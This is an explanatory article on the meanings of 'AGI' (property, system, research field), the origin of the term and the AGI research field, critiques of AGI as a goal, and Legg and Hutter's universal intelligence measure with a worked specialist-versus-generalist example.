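# Three meanings of "AGI", and how artificial general intelligence differs from human-level AI

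## What "AGI" can mean: a property, a system or a research field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including ones that its builders did not prepare it for. People also use "AGI" for a machine with this ability, and for the branch of AI research that studies the ability and tries to build such machines. A related idea is human-level AI, which is AI that performs at least as well as humans do. Many writers treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. This causes few problems in casual talk, but the difference matters when somebody forecasts a date for AGI, writes AGI into a contract, or argues that AGI is a threat.

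### The basic concepts

The "general" in the name distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, meaning systems that can do only a particular set of tasks. When researchers took up the term in the early 2000s, practically all working AI was narrow. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in a 2026 essay on the term, gives the examples of models that recognize zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. Even a chess program that can beat every living player is narrow. Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that such a program cannot see or solve algebra problems.

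The chess program lacks general intelligence. A page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person who has seen both can conceive of a huge dam reinforced with honeycomb. People have to learn dam-building and physics, because evolution gave them no instinct for either. General intelligence is the capacity that lets them learn so many unrelated things.

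The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, called general intelligence "the ability to learn anything", which is too broad if taken literally. Even human learning favors some problems over others. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is the simpler problem by any objective measure. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, says it is broadly accepted that neither humans nor any other real system, with limited time and memory, will have unlimited generality. "General" therefore means broad, to a greater or lesser degree.

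A system's generality is how many kinds of task it can handle or learn, and its level is how well it does them. The two vary separately, and much confusion about AGI comes from treating them as one. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a paper from late 2024, recommends measuring them separately for this reason. It gives the example that one AI system could write a new bedtime story every day with your children as the characters and another could beat any human at Go, but no single system at that time could do both. The Go program had a superhuman level but almost no generality. A ten-year-old child, by contrast, is mediocre at nearly everything by adult standards but can take up nearly anything.

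A system might cover many tasks because its makers trained it on all of them, or because it can handle tasks that are new to it. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson emphasizes the ability to handle new tasks. He places every intelligent system somewhere along a dimension of generality, which he defines by the system's ability to handle "variety, complexity, and novelty". A long list of skills shows that a system can handle variety, but it is weaker evidence that the system can handle novelty.

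Human-level AI is defined by comparison with human abilities, which generality alone does not require. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes two readings of the term. On the strict reading, the AI must match people in every capacity that makes up human intelligence. On the looser one, its strengths may make up for its weaknesses, though the wiki adds that nobody has a clear account of how to weigh them against each other. Superintelligent machines would "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", according to a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the writer Jasmine Sun quotes in her essay *agi (disambiguation)* on the site jasmi.news.

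Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence don't fit on a single scale. By definition, general AI differs from narrow AI in breadth, while superintelligence differs from human-level AI in how well it performs. A single scale has no place for a system that is very general but performs poorly, or for one that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at remembering the previous week. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a draft on the website of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, criticizes the familiar ranking, which places AGI at about human level between narrow AI and superintelligence, and doubts that intelligence has a single linear order.

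### Why "strong AI" is a poor synonym

Older texts often use "strong AI" where newer ones use "AGI". The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it that way, for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. But the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase differently in a 1980 paper, for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands, rather than merely behaving as if it did. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that programs are useful tools for studying minds.

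Searle's question is whether a machine understands, regardless of how many tasks it can perform. He could accept that a machine outdoes people at every intellectual job and still deny that it understands a word. If a simple program with only one skill could have some dim inner life by virtue of its programming, it would support Searle's "strong AI" but would not count as an AGI. Proulx (2007), summarizing an article by Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, reports that Goertzel preferred "AGI" to Kurzweil's "strong AI" because it avoids confusion with Searle's use of the term.

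People still use "strong AI" to mean AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, so the EA Forum wiki calls the term "multiply ambiguous". By contrast, the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) says that AGI is "fundamentally different from Strong AI". "Weak AI" and "narrow AI" are confused in the same way, although "weak AI" in Searle's sense is a view about what programs can show and "narrow AI" is a kind of program. The international standard on AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) has a section headed "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", and usage has moved in the same direction.

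### The three senses

Even when distinguished from "strong AI", "AGI" has three meanings, and English grammar can help show which one a speaker intends.

When "AGI" names a property, it is a mass noun like "strength" or "patience", with no plural and no "an", and one can ask how much of it a machine has. Merriam-Webster's *AGI* entry puts this sense first, as the "potential capability" of computer systems "to match or exceed human cognitive abilities". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also uses the term mainly for a capability, "human-level general capability". Because both definitions require matching humans, a machine either has the capability or lacks it. Without that requirement, a machine could have any amount of general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates, the computer scientist Pei Wang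 (2007) writes that many researchers see intelligence as a matter of degree. For them, he adds, the useful question is how to measure a computer's intelligence, not "Is AGI possible?"

As the name of a system, "AGI" is a count noun: an AGI, two AGIs, the first AGI. Merriam-Webster lists the plural and gives as its second sense "an artificial intelligence system having this capability". Counting calls for a threshold. If general intelligence comes in degrees, somebody has to decide how much of it makes a machine an AGI, and writers set the bar at very different heights:

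- The old LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* entry asks for "a machine capable of behaving intelligently over many domains", and warns against direct comparison with people.
- Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, from the university's institute for human-centered AI, requires "general, human-level (or beyond) ability" to learn, reason and apply knowledge.
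- Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, counts only "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist", one that can plan and carry out useful experiments.

The same machine could meet the wiki's definition and fail Bennett's test without any of these writers being wrong about it.

The dictionary entry omits the research field, though many specialists first met the term in that sense. Used this way, "AGI" names a field, as "chemistry" or "surgery" does, with its own conferences, founders, journals and unsolved problems. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel state that the term roughly "refers to AI research and development" that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. They also give AGI an engineering goal, to build practical systems with a high level of general intelligence,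 and a scientific goal, to understand what general intelligence is. These are goals of an activity, not of a property or a machine. According to the publisher's description of the book that launched the field, its editors, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, likewise gave the name to a "body of work".

No single author seems to have distinguished all three meanings. Bennett comes close, since he introduces AGI in its simplest form as a machine with human intellect and in the next sentence calls it "a well established and rigorous field of research". Rapaport moves from one sense to another within a few lines. He first defines artificial general intelligence as "the attempt to produce" one system that would combine the skills of most or all narrow programs, then asks what follows if "an AGI" exceeds human intelligence. Readers are unlikely to be confused, because the article "an" shows that he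 now means a system.

Grammar does not always show which meaning is intended, though. English speakers also use "AGI" without an article, as in "once we build AGI" or "a company close to AGI", where it could mean the property or the machine. Merriam-Webster's recent press examples include an OpenAI executive with the title "CEO of AGI deployment". Here "AGI" presumably means a system, because companies deploy systems, but only the word "deployment" indicates this.

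A more reliable test is to replace "AGI" with "general intelligence in machines", "a machine with general intelligence" and "AGI research" in turn, and see which of them preserves the speaker's point. If two of them do, the sentence is ambiguous, and it is worth using the longer phrase that fits the intended meaning.

People who use "AGI" in the same sense can still disagree about how to define it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions "without marking the difference". In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares three prominent proposals. One ranks systems by performance and breadth, another scores them against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and the third measures how efficiently they learn new skills. Aguilera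 Briones concludes that the three proposals measure different quantities. These disagreements concern the property and how much of it a machine must have. Two people who resolved them could still misunderstand each other if one used "AGI" to mean the machine and the other used it to mean the research field.

### Four sentences about AGI

The claim "AGI comes in degrees" is true if "AGI" means the property, at least on the view of intelligence that most AGI researchers hold. One framework from 2025 adapts psychologists' test batteries to AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that it gives the language model GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. The claim is false if "AGI" means a system. AGIs may differ in how far they exceed the threshold, just as some adults are older than others, but once the threshold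 is fixed, a machine either meets it or doesn't. If "AGI" means the research field, the claim makes no sense.

If "AGI" means a system, "AGI will arrive in 2028" is a forecast that can turn out true or false, but only if the forecaster has named a threshold. Toner notes that serious people announced the achievement of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. If "AGI" means a property, which grows by degrees, the sentence is incomplete until it specifies a degree. If "AGI" means the research field, the sentence is false, because the field began some twenty years earlier.

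The sentence "AGI began in the 2000s" fits the research field well. Wang dates the field to the Goertzel and Pennachin book, whose compilation started in 2001, and a conference series and journal followed in 2008 and 2009. If "AGI" means a machine, the sentence is false by any threshold in common use. It could also be about the term alone, for which Merriam-Webster gives 2002 as the first known use in the senses it lists.

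Even the field's starting date is disputable. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* page traces the field's aim to the founding proposals of AI in the 1950s. According to Wang, many AGI researchers regard their subject as simply the original AI, with the G added because "AI" had come to mean work on specific problems. On this view, the 2000s gave an existing project a new label and its own meetings.

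"AGI is dangerous" could be true in all three senses, but each calls for different evidence. If "AGI" means a system, the sentence is a claim about what some machine would do, which depends on the machine's aims and powers as well as its generality. The LessWrong Wiki accordingly divides AGIs into Friendly and Unfriendly ones and attaches the existential risk to the Unfriendly. If "AGI" means the property, the sentence means that generality itself adds hazard, which would already apply to some degree to any fairly general system now in use. If "AGI" means the field, the sentence is a criticism of researchers and their work, and the natural remedy is to slow or stop the research.

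Wang responds to worries about danger by defending the research field, saying that most AGI researchers think progress in AGI research will benefit humanity and that answering the open safety questions requires faster research. A critic concerned only with the machine might accept that the research is useful and still not want anyone to switch it on.

Wang's page also lists eight common objections to AGI, which he and Goertzel first answered in 2007. The objections concern different senses of the term, so a reply to one may not answer the others. "There is no such a thing as general intelligence" is about the property, "AGI is impossible" is most naturally about the system, and "AGI is already included in the current AI" and "AGI research is not fruitful" are about the field.

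### Two inferences that fail

An argument can shift from one sense of "AGI" to another without the word changing. For example, someone might go from "this model shows some general intelligence" to "this model is an AGI". That step moves from an amount of a property to membership in a class, so it needs a further premise about how much is enough. Nobody would accept the same step from "she has some money" to "she is a rich woman", but with AGI the gap is easy to miss because a middle line such as "so the model has AGI" sounds natural in either sense.

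In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in the language model GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as AGI. More demonstrations could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had no agreed threshold.

Wang cautions that claims of the form "this AGI system possesses capability X" often rest on one successful instance of X, which does not show reliable competence across most cases. A model can also fall short of being an AGI and still have general intelligence. Toner makes this point about the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which was below human level in most respects but clearly general in a way that AI systems before large language models had not been.

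Another mistake is to treat a claim about AGI as a system as if it were a claim about AGI as a research field. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that an AGI is impossible. In outline, they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, that emulation requires a mathematical model able to predict the system's behavior, and that no such model is possible for a system as complex as the brain. Rapaport rejects the argument. He says they show only that the task is beyond present mathematical techniques, and he doubts that a machine would have to copy the brain perfectly to be as intelligent as a person. But even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that an AGI system is impossible, it does not follow that AGI research is futile.

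The impossibility of an AGI would not make AGI research pointless, unless building one is the field's only aim. Wang and Goertzel describe understanding general intelligence as another of its aims. Researchers could make progress on that, and build systems with more general intelligence than today's, even if no machine ever reached the human level. Rapaport similarly views AI as a whole as an investigation into how much of cognition is computable, so a proof that some part is not computable would be one of the field's findings. Someone who thinks the money would be better spent elsewhere may still have a case, but would need grounds other than the impossibility of an AGI.

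### The same ambiguity in "AI", and two further uses

The term "artificial intelligence" also has more than one meaning. Thórisson remarks that it names "a field of research, as well as some of its products", and people say both "she studies AI" and "the AI crashed". This double use seldom misleads anyone, probably because the field and the products both plainly exist. The field of AGI exists too, but people disagree about whether any machine qualifies as AGI. A true statement about the research can therefore make a doubtful claim about machines seem more credible.

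Less commonly, some people treat AGI as an event, a line that the world will cross on a certain day. Sun expects in *agi (disambiguation)* that some company will one day "declare that it reached AGI first" and that everybody will then argue over whether it counts. Toner describes a related habit of predicting that things will be quite different "once we have AGI". The event use derives from the system sense, since the event is the appearance of the first machine to pass the threshold. It also assumes that there is one threshold, or that the various thresholds are close together. But Toner points out that current AI is far better at some things than at others, so AI may meet different definitions years apart. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends treating AGI as "a contested research space" about generality and adaptation, rather than as a milestone that a "winning" vendor can declare.

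The other use of "AGI" is narrower. According to the old LessWrong Wiki, people often meant not just any machine with general intelligence but "a design paradigm which mixes modules of different types". Such a design would combine modules that use explicit symbols and rules with modules that use learned numerical patterns, and modules derived from tidy theory with modules built from whatever worked. The wiki associates the approach with Goertzel and Voss and contrasts it with other routes to general intelligence, such as emulating a brain or evolving a program. A successful brain emulation would therefore be an AGI in the ordinary sense but not in this one. This meaning has faded, but people still identify the goal with one way of reaching it. Wang now complains that many people equate "AGI" with "large language model", unaware that AGI has other interpretations and can be pursued in other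 ways.

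## AGI as a research field and where its name came from

### How the name arose

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Ben Goertzel, who later spread the term, has come across is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. These systems could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

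Gubrud measured his systems against the human brain. Engineers could model the systems on the brain but didn't have to, and the systems did not need to be conscious or have any other quality irrelevant to the work. His criterion was whether they could replace people. His definition is therefore closer to human-level AI than to generality as such.

The phrase came up again around 2002, apparently without any influence from Gubrud. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, as he recounts in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but soon decided that it beat the alternatives. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*,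 he recalls that Pei Wang and Peter Voss, who both had chapters in the book, also took part in the discussion. He learned of Gubrud's article only a few years later, and Gubrud came to the second AGI conference.

The phrase appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel also disliked Kurzweil's "strong AI" because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to their creators. He pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue was a rather strong player. But he found fault with all three words of the new name too: "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real intelligence is totally general, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

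Gubrud had used the phrase for machines, but Goertzel and Pennachin used it for research that until then had no name, writing in their book's preface that "in this book we christen it" AGI. They thought this work differed from ordinary AI research because it aimed to engineer general intelligence "in the short term".

Sources disagree about when the book came out. Goertzel says 2005, Wang says 2006, and the bibliography of their 2012 chapter lists 2007, all for the same Springer volume. Formal citations usually give 2007, so that is the safest year to use. The book may have appeared late in 2006 with 2007 printed in it, as often happens, and 2005 may be when the editors finished their part, but both explanations are guesses. Dictionaries also disagree about the age of the term. Merriam-Webster dates it to 2002, which fits the emails about the title, and Dictionary.com gives "first recorded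 in 2005–10", which fits the book, but Gubrud's article is older than both dates.

### The field's institutions

Work on general-purpose AI had low standing at the time. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, that people dismissed anyone who spoke of building thinking machines as "a nutcase". Pennachin and Goertzel complained in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book, that other researchers treated the project like the search for a perpetual motion machine. They replied that AGI, unlike perpetual motion, is not ruled out by any known science, which made it "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one. They acknowledged that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful yet" and that some projects were still in the design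 phase.

In 2006 about 40 researchers met for the first AGI workshop. According to Wang, they had no common definition of AGI and no common plan for building it, but they agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole rather than one piece at a time. Mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept this view, so they started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and founded a society. Goertzel sometimes dates the conference series from 2006, presumably because he counts the workshop, while the AGI Society (2026), a nonprofit that hosts the conferences, dates it from 2008.

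The field is still small. The conference draws a little over 500 people a year, including those who watch online, according to the AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*. IceNews' *AI event* (2025) billed the 2025 meeting in Reykjavík as the world's leading AGI conference. The keynote speakers included Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the biologist Michael Levin and a research manager from Meta.

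In July 2026 the conference moved to San Francisco State University. The call for papers, the AGI Society's *AGI-26*, proposed special sessions on three subjects:

- neural-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules
- predictive coding, an approach to learning in which a network constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors
- "practical proto-AGI systems"

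The AGI-26 program added an investor day and a session on active inference, a related theory in which an agent acts to reduce its own surprise, according to Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026). The call's longer list of topics includes robotics, emotion and the philosophy of AI, but not large language models.

The organizers promised to "embrace different interpretations" of AGI, but in the same document they described the series as devoted to creating systems with general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond". So even the specialists sometimes use human ability to explain their goal to outsiders.

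### Wang's five targets

According to Wang, a typical AGI project has a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a mathematical or symbolic model of that theory, and a computer program that implements the model. Researchers all take human intelligence as their inspiration, but their theories differ because they describe it at different levels of abstraction and try to reproduce different things. Wang sorts their aims into five kinds, listed here from the most literal copy of a person to the most abstract.

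| Target | What researchers try to reproduce | Wang's examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The human brain, as faithfully as possible | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the neocortex | Some biological details may be impossible or pointless to copy |
| Behavior | The way people act | The Turing test, ChatGPT | Some human behavior has psychological or social causes that a machine need not share |
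| Capability | Solutions to practical problems that only people can currently solve | IBM's Watson, the Go program AlphaGo | No single problem defines intelligence, and special-purpose solutions are inflexible |
| Function | A set of mental functions such as learning, reasoning and perceiving | Soar, a long-running model of the mind's overall design | Existing techniques for the separate functions work badly together |
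| Principle | A general rule of rational or optimal behavior | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not explain everything about intelligence |

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no computer could run. NARS is Wang's reasoning system, built on the view that intelligence means adapting with limited resources. Neither needs to resemble a person, whereas a project aimed at structure or behavior succeeds only to the extent that its result is human-like. Wang warns that the best way to reach one target is usually a poor way to reach another. Someone simulating the cortex and someone proving theorems about ideal agents both work in AGI research, but neither may benefit much from the other's success. Researchers also disagree about what "general" means, and Wang identifies four readings.

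His classification of particular systems is debatable. He puts ChatGPT under behavior because it talks like a person, but capability would fit at least as well, since ChatGPT's users mostly care whether it solves their problems and OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do.

### The core AGI hypothesis

AGI researchers pursue different targets, but Wang and Goertzel describe them as united by the attitude that AI is one problem rather than a group of loosely related ones. In 2014 Goertzel called a sharper version of this view the "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that creating and studying machines with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying much narrower ones. He writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that most of the people around the AGI conferences have worked from some version of this assumption.

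The hypothesis is about research as much as about machines, and it is the main justification for a separate field. If building a broad system took only more of the same work as building narrow ones, ordinary AI research would eventually produce one, and a separate conference would be unnecessary. Pennachin and Goertzel had already argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers hold a related belief, that bundling special-purpose systems together cannot produce a general-purpose one.

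Large language models were a test of the hypothesis because they came from outside this community, from mainstream machine-learning researchers who trained neural networks to predict the next word of a text. In their survey of the field, Pennachin and Goertzel had written that neural networks had inspired fewer "frontal assaults" on AGI than some other methods. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a purely "emergentist" system, one whose higher abilities arise by themselves from low-level processes. In 2023 he admitted in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that part of this was no longer true, since language models handle complex language quite well.

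The belief about bundling has held up fairly well. A language model is a single network trained on a single task, predicting text, rather than a collection of specialist programs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is special because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". If he is right, broad systems do differ in kind from narrow ones, and the difference came from the choice of task rather than from a new design for a mind. Today's models also use other programs for things they do poorly, which is a little like bundling, although the language model still coordinates them.

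Goertzel does not think language models are an exception to the hypothesis, because he does not think they are general. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* he calls them "closed-scope" because they can do an enormous range of tasks, but only kinds that people have already demonstrated on the internet. He points out that a hundred years ago nobody had any idea how to do many of those tasks. People had to invent them, which a closed-scope system could not have done. He concluded that improving such models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI.

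Results from 2026 make that conclusion harder to defend. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews the evidence on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, including its scores on ARC-AGI-3. This test puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow whose answer was not on the internet for the model to learn. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

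A defender of the hypothesis could reply that puzzles and proofs are familiar kinds of task, even when the particular puzzle or proof is new. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, also cautions that a top score does not prove AGI. However, nobody has clearly distinguished a new example of an old task from a new kind of task, so almost any success can be classed as closed-scope after the fact. It is also debatable whether the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-6 were small enough to call the improvement step-by-step.

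Some of the field's pioneers remain unimpressed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better from far less data. But his objection is about efficiency, and a system could be general even if it learned inefficiently.

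The claim that broad intelligence differs in kind from narrow skill is still defensible, but the expectation that producing it would take a different research tradition has held up much less well. Pennachin and Goertzel gave their own design an "excellent chance" of success, but allowed that AGI might come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here".

### How companies took up the name

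The name reached the AI industry partly through Legg, who had suggested it and went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. In August 2010 his colleague Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI, and hesitated before saying the term. A profile of Hassabis on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes the pause as that of a man realizing he was stating his huge ambition out loud. In 2018 OpenAI put AGI into its charter, with a definition based on economically valuable work.

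Wang notes that several large companies have since called their results "steps towards AGI", though their methods extend deep learning or combine existing AI techniques. Musser writes that business leaders "co-opted" the term. That is a little unfair to DeepMind, given Legg's part in the term's history, but the meaning did shift. The researchers had used "AGI" for an open inquiry with many competing approaches, while companies use it mainly for a machine they intend to build, and they raise money on the prospect.

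In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that it had arrived, both referring to Astra. The AGI Society replied within days that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also objected to crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model had produced. The society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, beginning with Alan Turing's.

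The researchers have commercial interests of their own. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society and is chief executive of SingularityNET, an AI organization. The 2026 conference also had an investor day.

### Is AGI a good goal for research?

Some critics think AI researchers should not be aiming at AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) treat intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling behavior intelligent is partly calling it good or desirable. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that this is a social and political question that people tend to mistake for a technical one.

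The taxonomy by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identifies several choices involved in defining AGI. One is whether to measure it by economic value, as OpenAI does, which treats unpaid work as less important. Another is whether to count physical tasks. A well-known framework from Google DeepMind leaves them out without explaining why, while the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. A third choice is whether the machine must think as people do or only get the same results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept such choices but object to hiding them and to leaving them to a few large companies, which they say makes the outcome "a question of power divorced from legitimacy". They want more people to have a say in what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

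They also criticize the g factor, which matters because Goertzel liked the name AGI partly for its link to g. Test scores may correlate because of a single underlying ability, but other causes could produce the same correlations, and researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the statistics alone. Anyone who looked for a g factor in machines would face the same problem.

Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of co-authors went further in a 2025 paper, arguing against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research. Other critics focus on politics. In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" with too much influence on policy, and advise readers to ask which social problems its promoters want to paper over. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the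 scales" in debates about AI's effects on society.

Wang's introduction to the field, updated in February 2026, answers older objections, such as that AGI is impossible or mere hype, but not these. Still, AGI researchers have made arguments that bear on them. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel points out that biologists also lack a crisp definition of life, yet they study viruses and make synthetic organisms. Wang and Goertzel regard the definition of AGI as one of the questions the field exists to study. Wang adds that each interpretation has its own value and cannot replace the others.

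These are good answers to the charge of vagueness. They also suggest that the complaint about false agreement on a single goal applies more to the companies than to the field, whose members openly pursue five different goals. But the comparison with biology is limited, because biologists mostly study life that already exists and don't ask for vast investments to create it. AGI researchers want to build something new, so they have to choose what to build, and tolerating different definitions does not settle whose preferences should decide.

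## AGI as a property: measuring how general an intelligence is

If general intelligence comes in degrees, as most AGI researchers think, we can ask how much of it a machine has. The usual approach is to compare the machine with people, but this works badly when its abilities are nothing like a person's, and it doesn't explain what generality is. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, a project about the dangers of AI, points out that humans are clearly more general than fruit flies, but that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of what this means. Researchers have still proposed several formulas. The main difficulty is separating how general a system is from how capable it is, so that a system that excels at only one task doesn't count as general.

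### Universal intelligence

The best-known formula comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. An IQ score would not work because it only ranks a person against a population, and the population of machines is always changing. They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one phrase, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it mathematically.

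The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward of 1 if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

An agent's universal intelligence combines its success in all such environments:

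Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
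- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every computable environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

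The formula needs unequal weights because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They argue that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

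*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights given to those environments. The weights then need another justification, and they greatly affect the result.

### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in all three.

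| Complexity of environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Specialist's points | Generalist's reward | Generalist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | | **0.203** |

The specialist scores higher despite failing in two of the three environments. The generalist would have to raise its reward from 0.5 to about 0.62 in every environment to match it. Υ therefore mixes generality with level of performance, because excellent performance in one heavily weighted environment can make up for failure in the rest.

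The chess computer Deep Blue, a specialist, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they show that a crude learning program would score higher. This program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has earned the most reward. It would exploit some of the structure in many simple environments where Deep Blue would exploit none. But Deep Blue's score is low partly because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a tiny weight. In the invented example, a specialist in the 5-bit environment would likewise score only 0.031, an eighth of the score of the specialist in the 2-bit environment, though both are equally narrow.

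### The choice of reference computer

A specialist would usually find it harder to win with infinitely many environments instead of three, because each environment would have a smaller share of the total weight. The size of that share depends on the reference computer, since the same environment may need a short program on one computer and a long one on another. Changing the computer alters K by only a limited amount, which Legg and Hutter regard as some protection against this dependence. They admit that changing the computer can still change which of two agents is rated more intelligent.

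In an extreme case, an engineer could design a reference computer on which a one-bit program describes chess. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so all other environments together would have at most 1/2. A chess program that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score at least as high as an agent that earned half the reward in every computable environment.

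Legg and Hutter suggest avoiding such contrived machines by allowing only simple reference computers, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to pick one. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure can be unbiased only with some restriction of this kind. He also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a version of the measure with finite machines. Results with this name generally show that no method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally, so a measure must favor some environments over others to rank agents at all.

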